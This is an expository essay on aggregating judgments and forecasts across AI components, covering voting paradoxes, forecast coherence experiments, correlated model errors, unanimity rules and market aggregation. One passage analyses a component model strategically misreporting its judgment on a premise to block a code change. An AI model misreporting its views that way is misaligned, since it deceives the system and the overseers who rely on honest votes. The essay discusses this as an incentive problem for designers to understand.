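Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved an impossibility theorem that resembles Arrow's. It applies to two or more components that judge p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these statements. No aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule accepts every combination of complete and consistent judgments that the components might hold.
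2. The composite's judgments are always complete and consistent too.
3. All components count equally, so swapping two components' judgments changes nothing.
4. The composite's judgment on each statement depends only on the components' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The table above is nearly enough to prove it. A rule that meets the last two conditions can use only the number of votes for a statement, and must treat equal numbers alike. In the table, p, q and "not both" have two votes each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is too, because completeness then forces the rule to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q".

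For larger odd committees, we can add pairs of models, one answering yes to everything and the other no. Each pair adds one vote for p, one for q and one for "not both", so the three totals stay equal. For even committees, an equal split on p is enough, because the rule must then accept both p and "not p" or neither.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to restrict the judgments that components may hold, much as Black's condition restricts rankings. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the contradiction cannot occur if the voters can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the middle voter on every statement. The three code reviewers cannot form such a line because each is alone on one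 statement (model 3 on p, model 2 on q and model 1 on "p and q") and would therefore have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

A designer can also have the committee vote on only some of the statements. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the committee votes on p and on q and derives the rest by logic. It then accepts the code change, even though two of the three models would reject it. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each model works out its own answer to "p and q", and the committee votes only on that. The committee rejects the change but cannot give a reason that a majority supports, because one majority thinks the change fixes the bug and another thinks it breaks nothing.

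The premise-based procedure suits systems that have to explain their decisions or apply the same findings to later cases, but it also gives components a reason to misreport. Model 2 believes the change fixes the bug but breaks something else. If it cares only about blocking the change, it can falsely vote no on p. The committee then rejects p by two votes to one, and the change fails. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a model that cares only about the final decision has no reason to lie, because voting against its own view can only make the decision it prefers less likely.

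Porello proposes keeping majority voting but replacing ordinary logic with logics that have two kinds of "and" rather than one. The weaker kind joins p and q when some majority supports p and some majority, perhaps a different one, supports q. The stronger kind requires a single majority that supports both. The committee above accepts the code change's two merits together in the weaker sense and rejects them in the stronger sense, so it does not contradict itself. Somebody still has to decide which sense is enough for accepting the change, which is again the choice between following the votes on the premises and following the vote on the conclusion.

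### Forecasts from separate specialists

Many AI systems avoid voting by sending each question to one specialist, called its owner, and using the owner's probability as the answer. This leads to a similar problem, as in Kotawala's example of two election forecasts whose probabilities add up to 1.2.

Kotawala calls the distance from a composite's probabilities to the nearest coherent list the *compositional residual*. If exactly one of m outcomes must happen and the probabilities add up to S, the residual is usually

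|S − 1| / √m

and the nearest coherent list comes from subtracting (S − 1)/m from every number. The formula needs adjusting only when this would push a probability below zero. In one test, four specialists each received one possible answer to the question of which kind of company would have the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. They gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. The residual was therefore 1.50/2, or about 0.75. None of the specialists knew that the four answers covered every possibility.

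Kotawala proves that coherent specialists guarantee a coherent composite if and only if no constraint links one specialist's questions to another's. If one forecasts an election and another the weather, and nothing connects the two, any pair of coherent answers is coherent together. If a constraint rules out a pair of answers that are each coherent alone, the specialists can still give that pair. The theorem shows that specialists' answers can conflict, but not how often or how badly they do.

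A second result estimates the size of the clash from how much the specialists disagree. Suppose that every specialist has a coherent forecast for the whole set of questions and the system picks the owner of each question at random. For m outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the average squared residual is

(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

where v₁ is the variance between specialists in their probabilities for outcome 1, and so on. For example, let one specialist give the Republicans 0.6 and the Democrats 0.4, and let another give the reverse. Each variance is 0.01, so the formula predicts an average squared residual of 0.01. Half the time, the same specialist owns both questions and the residual is zero. The rest of the time, the probabilities add up to 1.2 or 0.8 and the squared residual is 0.02, so the average is indeed 0.01. In Kotawala's experiments, this formula and its equivalents for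 other kinds of link came within 7% of the measured value for three kinds of link out of four. For "A and B", the measured value was 17% below the prediction.

### How often specialists clash

The main experiment used 469 sets of linked questions, drawn from a published collection for testing forecasters' consistency and from the prediction market Polymarket. The specialists were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, and each gave eight probability estimates for every question. Kotawala corrected each model's forecasts to make them coherent across each set, then assigned each question to a model at random. Four random assignments per set gave 1,876 composite forecasts. Because of the correction, any incoherence in the composites must come from mixing the models.

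The table gives the share of these forecasts that were incoherent. Its other columns give mean residuals from a follow-up on fewer sets. The follow-up compared the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, first at the usual sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary, and then at temperature zero, which removes most of that variation.

| Link between questions | Incoherent | Four models | One model, usual temperature | One model, temperature zero |
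|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome happens | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| A statement and its negation | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The 66% figure for negations is close to the maximum possible, which is 75%. With four models and two questions, random assignment gives both questions to the same model a quarter of the time, and then no clash is possible.

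The one-model columns indicate that a system's specialists can clash even when they are all copies of the same model. Kotawala takes the results at temperature zero to rule out random sampling as the cause. But four identical runs, each corrected to be coherent, could not clash, so the runs must still have differed, perhaps because of how the provider processes requests in batches. A separate check on a panel of three different models is more convincing. Raising the number of estimates per question from 8 to 32 hardly changed the mean residuals, which should have shrunk if they came from sampling noise.

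Composite forecasts from stronger models were less severely incoherent, but just as often. Kotawala repeated the test on the Polymarket questions with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Of 268 composite forecasts, 97.8% were incoherent, compared with 94% for the weaker panel. The mean residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Any residual above zero counts as incoherent, so the percentages include many trivial cases, and more than half of the stronger panel's residuals were below 0.05.

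The harm also depends on who uses the forecasts. Kotawala compared the original forecasts with corrected ones on 1,252 bets with a single winning outcome. A bettor who divided a stake in proportion to the forecasts placed about 18% more on the winner, as a geometric average, when using the corrected ones. Two betting rules that remove incoherence themselves gained only about 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the harm came from the half of the forecasts with the largest residuals.

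### Repairs that fail and repairs that work

Giving specialists more information did not reliably help. When each specialist received the top five results of a web search, the mean residual over 30 sets rose slightly, from 0.260 to 0.283. The worst case was a question about world population in mid-2027. Each specialist found similar United Nations estimates and gave its own bracket a probability of around 0.7, so the probabilities added up to 2.22.

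Showing each specialist the full list of outcomes worked better, cutting the mean residual from 0.235 to 0.090 on 100 sets. Adding an instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 lowered it only to 0.081, a difference that could be chance. A specialist that answers one question cannot ensure that the probabilities sum to 1 without knowing the other specialists' answers. But when Kotawala also disclosed those answers in a test on 20 sets, every set remained incoherent. One likely reason is that the specialists all adjusted at once, each responding to answers that the others were about to change.

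A language model can also collect the answers and reconcile them. This reduced the mean residual from 0.214 to 0.028, although 15% of the sets still had residuals above 0.05 and 7% got worse.

Two repairs removed nearly all the incoherence. The first is to calculate the nearest coherent list, which takes about a millisecond and no further calls to a model. If the true probabilities obey the assumed links, this correction cannot move the forecast further from them, because the nearest coherent list is at least as close as the original to every coherent list. On resolved questions, the correction improved accuracy for every kind of link except "A or B", where accuracy fell slightly, possibly by chance. Kotawala suspects that some of those questions were resolved in ways that broke the assumed link.

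The other successful repair uses a planner, a model that can query the specialists repeatedly before it submits a full set of probabilities. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, the mean residual was 0.009, or 0.004 if the prompt mentioned coherence. With GPT-5.5, the residual was zero in all 200 trials. The planners made between 6.5 and 7 specialist calls per outcome, compared with one for simple routing. A planner probably succeeds because a single component writes all the probabilities, so the composite's forecast is coherent whenever the planner's is. Kotawala measured only the coherence of the planners' forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they used the specialists' information well.

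Most of this evidence comes from simulated routing, and real systems rarely assign linked questions at random. When a planner chose the specialists for 20 sets and wrote instructions for each, the mean residual was 0.113, about half of the 0.231 under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were still incoherent. The measure and the calculated repair also require an explicit list of the links between questions. Software with fixed output formats can supply this list, but when components exchange free text, somebody would first have to work out which claims constrain each other, and Kotawala does not solve that problem.

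### Why averaging stays coherent

If every component forecasts every question, averaging their answers avoids the clash. Suppose two components give an event the probabilities a and b, and therefore give its negation 1 − a and 1 − b. The averages are

(a + b)/2 and (2 − a − b)/2, which add up to 1.

The same holds for any set of linked questions, because an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If one component gives two parties probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, averaging gives each party 0.5, whereas taking one number from each component can give probabilities that sum to 1.2. However, averaging k components requires k times as many forecasts, which routing to specialists is meant to avoid.

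Averaging the votes in the code review gives coherent probabilities. If we treat each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". The contradiction appears only when the committee rounds each average to yes or no. A system that keeps the fractions can pass them on without contradiction, and needs to round only when it finally accepts or rejects the change.

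This guarantee covers forecasts made at one moment. Over time, a composite that always takes a simple average of its components' forecasts can still make bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose one component gives each of two software releases, A and B, a 0.9 chance of shipping on time, and another gives each a 0.1 chance. Both treat the releases as independent. The average probability that A ships on time is 0.5, and the average probability that both do is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The composite's probability that B ships on time, given that A does, is therefore 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

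Suppose A ships on time. Neither component changes its forecast for B, so the new average is 0.5 instead of 0.82. A trader who expects this can sell the composite a ticket on B for 0.82, with a refund if A is late, and buy it back for 0.50 if A ships on time. With a small side bet that A will be late, the trader makes 0.16 whether or not A is late. The composite can prevent this by giving more weight to components whose forecasts come true. The optimist gave A nine times the probability that the pessimist did, so the optimist should now have nine times the weight. The weighted average for B is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, as the composite's earlier forecasts implied.

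Averaging several answers from one model reduces variance, and with it the share of error due to variance, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence". That share is a different quantity from Kotawala's residual, and either can be zero when the other is not. A composite that gives both parties 0.6 every time has a residual but no variance. A forecaster that gives the parties 0.9 and 0.1 on one run and 0.1 and 0.9 on the next has no residual on either run, but high variance between runs.

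The share of error due to variance can also rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance from 0.03 to 0.02, total error falls by three quarters, but that share rises from 25% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for systems that act in the world, because an agent usually cannot return to its starting point and try again.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

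A forecaster that gives the losing party 0.99 and the winning party 0.01 is coherent but inaccurate. Incoherent forecasts can also be made coherent in ways that give very different results. For the IPO question, subtracting the same amount from each number turns the forecast of 0.39 into about 0.02, while dividing every number by the total of 2.50 turns it into 0.16. Both methods produce forecasts that sum to 1, and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer either.

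The method used to make a system coherent can affect its accuracy more than whether it becomes coherent. Kotawala compared several such methods by their Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Adjusting a model's separate answers to the nearest coherent set reduced the score by 5.5%. Asking the model for all the linked forecasts in a single prompt reduced it by 30%. A prompt-based method meant to make the model more consistent increased it by 43%.

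The *Condorcet jury theorem* is the classic argument that groups are accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters each choose the right one with the same probability, independently of one another. If that probability is above one half, a majority vote among three or more voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

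The theorem bears on the choice between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion. Suppose models judge each premise correctly with probability 0.6, independently, and both premises are true. A large committee that votes on the premises will almost certainly reach the right conclusion. If it votes on the conclusion, only 36% of its models will accept it, and the committee will almost certainly be wrong. In small committees, neither procedure is always better. With three models, when both premises are true, voting on the premises is right 42% of the time and voting on the conclusion 30%. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises is right 77% of the time and voting on the conclusion 85%.

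These calculations assume independent errors, but language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of these errors had an obvious common cause, such as a question about a document that no model had seen or a court ruling issued after their training.

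In Manrique and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 15 models beat 11 of them. The average model scored about 75%, so someone who did not know which models were best would have gained from the vote. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, which is true only in comparison with the best models. However, 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would form a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors and differences in question difficulty removed most of the benefit that the jury theorem would predict.

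Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is weak because each question had four options, and if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors more directly. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Their mathematical model gives each voter a hidden score that is partly common to all voters and partly its own. If each voter is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

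Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. With voters who are right 80% of the time, the formula then gives an error rate of about 14%, however many voters there are. A single voter's error rate is 20%, so even an unlimited committee would remove less than a third of the errors.

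Repeated runs of a single model were worse still. The median correlation between them was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely reduced the loss from errors. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that averaging leaves bias unchanged, since a model that makes the same mistake on every run has little variance to remove.

Two models' errors can also be more or less correlated on good items than on bad ones, which affects how many approvals a committee should require. Li and Hai chose each committee's threshold using half of the items and tested it on the other half. Thresholds that accounted for the relative severity of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item, but assumed independent errors, reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Including the measured correlations gave a smaller further reduction, to 50.77. Both halves came from the same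 four benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on new kinds of task.

Correlated errors can even make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a divided vote. For example, five reviewers might each independently approve a good program with probability 0.8, while bad programs contain a flaw that all five miss a quarter of the time and all five catch otherwise. All five then approve 33% of good programs and 25% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is only weak evidence that a program is good. Good programs get exactly four approvals 41% of the time and bad programs never do, so a four-to-one vote for approval proves that the program is good.

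## Unanimity rules and incomplete preferences

Some AI systems switch to a new option only if none of their components objects. A coding system, for example, might accept a change only if the model that wrote it, the model that tested it and the model that checked its security all approve. Unlike majority voting, this rule never produces a cycle, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

### Five pizzas and two vetoes

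John Wentworth, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), gives an example in which John and David share a pizza. They accept an offer to swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The five pizzas make ten pairs. Both members rank sausage first and cheese last, which settles seven pairs, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about the other two because David prefers anchovy to both mushroom and pepperoni, while John prefers both to anchovy. The committee therefore has preference gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni, and in each case it keeps whichever pizza it already has.

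The order of the offers can determine which pizza the committee ends up with. If it starts with cheese, it accepts whichever of anchovy and pepperoni is offered first and later refuses the other. A member who looks ahead could exploit this. David might veto pepperoni while the committee still has cheese, hoping that the next offer will be anchovy. Wentworth's example excludes such tactics by assuming that members compare each offer only with the pizza they have.

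### Why a gap is not a tie

A gap in the group's preferences can't be treated as a tie by giving both options the same utility. Mushroom would then have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have the same utility, even though both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Treating gaps as ties would also expose the committee to a money pump. If it were indifferent, it would let a trader swap its pepperoni for anchovy, and then the anchovy for mushroom, for free. The trader could then charge a fee to swap the mushroom for pepperoni, and start again.

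Wentworth calls preferences *strongly incomplete* if the chooser prefers one option to another but has a gap between each of them and some third option. No utility function can fit such preferences. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, treating gaps as ties works. Two options that each have a gap with a third must then have a gap with each other, so the options fall into groups, with gaps inside each group and consistent preferences between groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utilities. If the shop stopped selling pepperoni, for example, we could give cheese 0, mushroom and anchovy 1 each, and sausage 2.

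This result depends on how finely the options are listed. Suppose the shop adds mushroom pizza with a free drink, which both members prefer to plain mushroom. If David still prefers anchovy to either mushroom option, and John still prefers either mushroom option to anchovy, the group's preferences are strongly incomplete again. The drink shows that the group has a gap between anchovy and mushroom rather than indifference, as the biscuit did for tea and coffee.

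Mandler argues that gaps are also much more common than ties. Two people choosing a film may each claim to be indifferent and ask the other to decide. Mandler concludes that they are more likely to be unable to rank the films, because exact indifference would be a coincidence.

### No money pump, but missed gains

The pizza committee accepts a swap only if both members are better off after paying any fee. No series of such swaps can return it to its original pizza with less money, because each member would then be worse off than at the start. One coherent member with a veto is enough to prevent this, as long as that member dislikes losing money.

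A unanimity rule would also have protected the three models whose majority votes on plans A, B and C formed a cycle. On every pair of plans, one model disagrees with the other two, so the committee would refuse every swap and pay no fees. But it would keep whichever plan it started with, so whoever chose the starting plan would determine the outcome.

A committee with vetoes can still miss a sure gain. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and the shop offers only two swaps, first mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza, even though both prefer pepperoni and could have got it by accepting both swaps.

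Knowing the offers in advance doesn't help. John can foresee that once they had anchovy, David would veto the swap to pepperoni, so John still refuses to give up the mushroom. Foresight limited the majority committee's losses to a single fee, but here David would have to commit in advance not to veto that swap.

In Wentworth's version, each offer lets the committee swap whatever it has for the new pizza, so it can go directly from mushroom to pepperoni if someone offers pepperoni. The missed gain then appears only on average. Suppose a coin flip decides between two situations. In one, the committee has mushroom and is offered only anchovy. In the other, it has anchovy and is offered only pepperoni. Because either member can veto a swap, the committee refuses both offers, and the average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. Accepting both would raise the averages to 2.5 and 2, since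 each member would lose 1 in one situation and gain 2 in the other.

Wentworth claimed in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a unanimous committee does not throw away resources. He withdrew that claim in 2023 and now argues that the members would sign a contract that fills the gaps in their shared preferences, though some proposed choice rules avoid missed gains without filling those gaps. A unanimous committee does still avoid sure losses. But the pizza example shows that sticking with the status quo, as Mandler recommends to people who cannot rank their options, can mean missing gains.

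### Modelling a chooser as a committee

*Why Subagents?* also claims the converse, that any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match those of some committee that requires unanimity. The essay draws preferences as arrows between options, and counts the chooser as preferring B to A whenever a chain of arrows leads from A to B. This definition makes preferences transitive, so the claim does not cover someone who would swap A for B and B for C but refuse to swap A for C directly.

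We can build such a committee by adding two members for each gap. If no chain of arrows connects two options, we can add a preference between them in either direction without creating a cycle, and then extend the result to a complete ranking. We do this once in each direction, so the two new members rank the options in opposite orders. Every member keeps all the chooser's original preferences, so the committee agrees on exactly the pairs the chooser ranked. A finite list of options has finitely many gaps, so its committee is finite too, but an infinite list may need infinitely many members.

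Usually a smaller committee will do. The smallest possible number of members is the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza committee. To get an order dimension of 3, suppose a chooser prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. The possible toppings are ham, olives and onions. There is a gap between a ham pizza and an olive-and-onion pizza, so some member must prefer the ham. That member cannot also prefer olives alone to ham and onions, because the ranking would have to run

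ham > olives and onions > olives > ham and onions > ham,

which is a cycle. Each topping therefore needs its own member, and every extra topping adds one more. For large sets of preferences, the order dimension may be impractical to calculate. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that even deciding whether three members are enough is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

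The order dimension describes a chooser's preferences, not what is inside the chooser, so someone who saw only the pizza choices could not tell how many people made them. For example, adding a third member who ranked anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, and agreed with the others about cheese and sausage, would not change the group's choices.

A single taster could make exactly the same choices as the pizza committee. Suppose the taster scores cheese 0, mushroom 2, anchovy 2.6, pepperoni 3.2 and sausage 5, and swaps only for an improvement of more than 1. The taster would swap mushroom for pepperoni, which scores 1.2 higher, but wouldn't swap anchovy with either, because it is within 1 of both. This taster has one goal and ignores small gains, as a thermostat with a dead band ignores small changes in temperature.

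More observations could rule out this explanation. Suppose a chooser always accepts a free drink added to either pizza, but never swaps mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, whether or not either comes with a drink. If a single taster with a threshold made these choices, the drink would have to add more than the threshold to each pizza's score. The higher-scoring pizza with a drink would then beat the other pizza without one by more than the threshold, so the taster would swap the other pizza for it, which this chooser never does.

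Even then, the chooser need not contain several agents. Mandler describes a person who finds several rankings reasonable and forms a preference only when all of them agree. Those rankings could be considerations in one decision process, with no goals of their own. *Why Subagents?* hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, but the representation result does not show that people contain one. Showing that would require evidence about what happens inside the chooser. Chawla and colleagues also lacked such evidence for the multiple rankings they fitted to language models.

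### Arrow's theorem without complete rankings

As *Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out, Arrow's theorem does not apply if the composite's preferences can be incomplete. A unanimity rule satisfies all the other premises, including transitivity.

Yet giving up completeness allows few rules other than unanimity. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, considers a finite committee that ranks at least three options. The rule must satisfy Arrow's unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence conditions, and always produce transitive preferences, which may have gaps. Weymark proves that every such rule has exactly one *oligarchy*, a group of one or more components with two powers:

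- If every member prefers X to Y, the composite prefers X to Y, whatever the other components prefer.
- If any member prefers X to Y, the composite does not rank Y at least as high as X.

If two members of the oligarchy disagree about a pair, the composite must therefore leave that pair unranked. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. In the pizza committee, both members belong to the oligarchy.

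The proof uses the smallest decisive group, where a group is decisive if its shared preferences always prevail. This group has the first power by definition. To show that it also has the second, suppose some of its members prefer X to Y. If the rest of the group agrees, the composite prefers X to Y. Otherwise, consider a third option, W. Let those who prefer X to Y rank W between them, let the rest of the group rank W below both, and let everyone outside the group rank W on top. The whole group prefers X to W, so the composite does too. If the composite ranked Y at least as high as X, it would also prefer Y to W, by transitivity. But only the rest of the group prefers Y to W, so it would be decisive by itself, and the original group would not be the smallest. The composite therefore does not rank Y at least as high as X, and by independence this holds wherever the components actually rank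 W.

If the rule must also treat all components equally, the oligarchy must include them all. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, only one rule remains: the composite ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every component does. A designer could instead give vetoes to two models out of five, but the other three would have no influence on any pair of options about which both veto-holders have a strict preference.

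Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking many pairs. If n components rank the options at random and independently, they all agree on a given pair with probability 2/2ⁿ. That is 1/2 for two components, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. AI models often agree more than this, which would leave fewer pairs unranked. But if they agree because they make the same mistakes, their vetoes offer less protection.

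A group can instead keep completeness and require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this also leads to an oligarchy, except that disagreements among its members produce ties instead of gaps. The pizza committee would then be indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, and between anchovy and pepperoni, which would expose it to the money pump with two free swaps. Weymark notes that if no individual is indifferent between any options, both approaches leave the same options unbeaten. The choice between them therefore matters more for a committee that trades repeatedly than for one that chooses once from a list.

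A designer could weaken transitivity further and require only that the composite's preferences contain no cycles. Blair and Pollak (1982) show that if there are more options than individuals, at least one individual can still veto some pairwise decisions. The share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

Incomplete preferences may also leave no single best option. A finite list always has at least one unbeaten option, but it can have several. If sausage were unavailable, pepperoni and anchovy would both be unbeaten, and John and David would need a default or a tie-break to choose. Requiring the composite's ranking to have a best option may bring back the original difficulty. *Graph Aggregation* describes a variant of Arrow's theorem that Pini and colleagues proved in 2009 for incomplete rankings with a best or a worst option.

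### When members reserve judgment

The components may also have incomplete preferences. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that the Pareto condition then leaves out a kind of agreement. If some members prefer policy A to policy B and the rest cannot decide, the condition does not apply, even though no member thinks B is at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group should not think so either. So if every member is undecided between two options, the group must be too.

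In their model, each member has a set of utility functions, and ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if all the functions in the set agree. Suppose there is at least one pair of outcomes that every member's functions rank the same way. Then the group satisfies the new principle if and only if, for every way of picking one function from each member, the group's own set includes a weighted sum of those functions, up to an added constant. By contrast, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that under the Pareto condition each of the group's functions must be such a weighted sum, but the group's set need not include one for every way of picking the members' functions.

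Suppose two models score plans for speed and cheapness, and both allow any weight on speed from 40% to 60%. One plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for cheapness, and the other scores the reverse. At a weight of 40%, the fast plan gets 4 and the cheap plan 6. At 60% the totals are reversed, so neither model can rank the plans. The Pareto condition alone would let the group adopt 60% as its only weight and prefer the fast plan. The new principle requires the group to keep the whole range, which leaves the plans unranked.

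The principle causes problems when members are unsure about probabilities rather than values. In a companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Kurata and Nakamura give the example of two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo gives both of them a utility of 0. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other, these utilities are swapped. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

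Ann's expected utility from the reform is 10 at a probability of 0.8, and Bob's is 10 at 0.2, so neither concludes that the status quo is at least as good. Under the principle, the group therefore cannot rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Yet the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally should prefer the status quo. The apparent agreement is spurious because Ann and Bob reach it by relying on opposite probabilities. If tastes differ enough, a group that respects such agreements must follow one member's tastes alone, unless all the members whose tastes count share a single exact probability estimate.

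Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the principle to cases where members rank the relevant outcomes in the same way. The group can then take everyone's tastes into account, but however you pick one probability estimate from each member, the group's own set of estimates must include some weighted average of those picked. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 from the reform in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, so she is undecided. Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so he is opposed. If the group adopted 0.8, it would favour a reform that neither of them supports.

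A group can sometimes reach a complete ranking more easily when its members clearly disagree than when they share the same doubt. In this example, the group could use a single probability of 0.5, since 0.5 lies between any estimate of Ann's and any of Bob's. If both instead thought the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, no single number would work, because they might both pick 0.2 or both pick 0.8. The group would have to keep both estimates.

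A group that must always decide can keep a range of probabilities for its judgments and use a separate rule for its choices, such as picking the option with the best worst-case expected utility. Its choices then satisfy the limited principle only in a weaker form, but the group can always decide without first agreeing on a single probability.

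## Markets without a single utility function

A market also runs on consent, but traders only have to agree to their own trades and can't veto a deal between two others. Most markets have no *representative agent*, the economists' term for a single utility maximizer whose choices would match those of the whole group. This is true even if every trader has a utility function and they all respond to the same prices.

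### The same offer at the same prices

Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are

Alice: log p + ½ log m

Bob: ½ log p + log m

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Suppose the price is 3 peppers per mushroom. If Alice holds p peppers and m mushrooms, one more mushroom adds about 1/(2m) to her utility and one more pepper adds about 1/p, so she stops trading when p/(2m) = 3, at 6 peppers per mushroom. Bob stops when 2p/m = 3 for his own holdings, at 1.5 peppers per mushroom. These ratios don't depend on how rich either of them is, so the price can be 3 whether Alice or Bob owns nearly everything.

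An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would leave her with 180,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms. Her utility would rise by log 1.5 − ½ log 2, or about 0.06, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he would end up with 90,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms. His utility would change by ½ log 3 − log 2, or about −0.14, so the market refuses. Although the offer is twice the market price, Bob would lose too much by giving up half his mushrooms. He would gain by selling 1,000 at the same rate.

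This shows that prices alone do not determine how a market responds. A utility function could still explain the difference, because the two markets hold different amounts of peppers, and a single person might also answer differently with 120,000 peppers than with 30,000. Suppose instead that both markets hold 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly all of them, she accepts the offer, because doubling her peppers matters more to her than halving her mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly all of them, he refuses. The prices now differ, but no utility function over the market's total peppers and mushrooms can fit both answers.

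*New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011) describes such groups more generally. If a group never settles for an outcome when another would suit all its members better, it acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights reflect each member's power and can shift when prices or incomes change. In Alice and Bob's market, each trader's weight is their share of the wealth, so the market's ranking of total stocks changes whenever wealth moves between them.

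### What carries over from the traders to the market

A change in prices makes some traders richer and others poorer, so wealth can move without anyone giving anything away. Suppose Carol starts each day with 12 mushrooms and Dan with 12 peppers. Carol eats two mushrooms with each pepper, Dan eats two peppers with each mushroom, and neither has any use for leftovers. They trade with a dealer who sets the price.

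| Price of a mushroom | Carol buys | Dan buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 peppers | 9.6 mushrooms, 4.8 peppers | 3 mushrooms, 6 peppers | 12.6 mushrooms, 10.8 peppers |
| ½ pepper | 6 mushrooms, 3 peppers | 4.8 mushrooms, 9.6 peppers | 10.8 mushrooms, 12.6 peppers |

Together, Carol and Dan want more mushrooms when mushrooms are expensive, because a high price makes Carol rich and she likes mushrooms. On the expensive day, their holdings are worth 36 peppers, and the cheap day's purchases would have cost 34.2. On the cheap day, their holdings are worth 18 peppers, and the expensive day's purchases would have cost 17.1. So on each day they could have afforded what they chose on the other. Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, someone who chooses X when Y is affordable never chooses Y when X is affordable. Carol and Dan's total purchases break this axiom, even though each of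 them obeys it.

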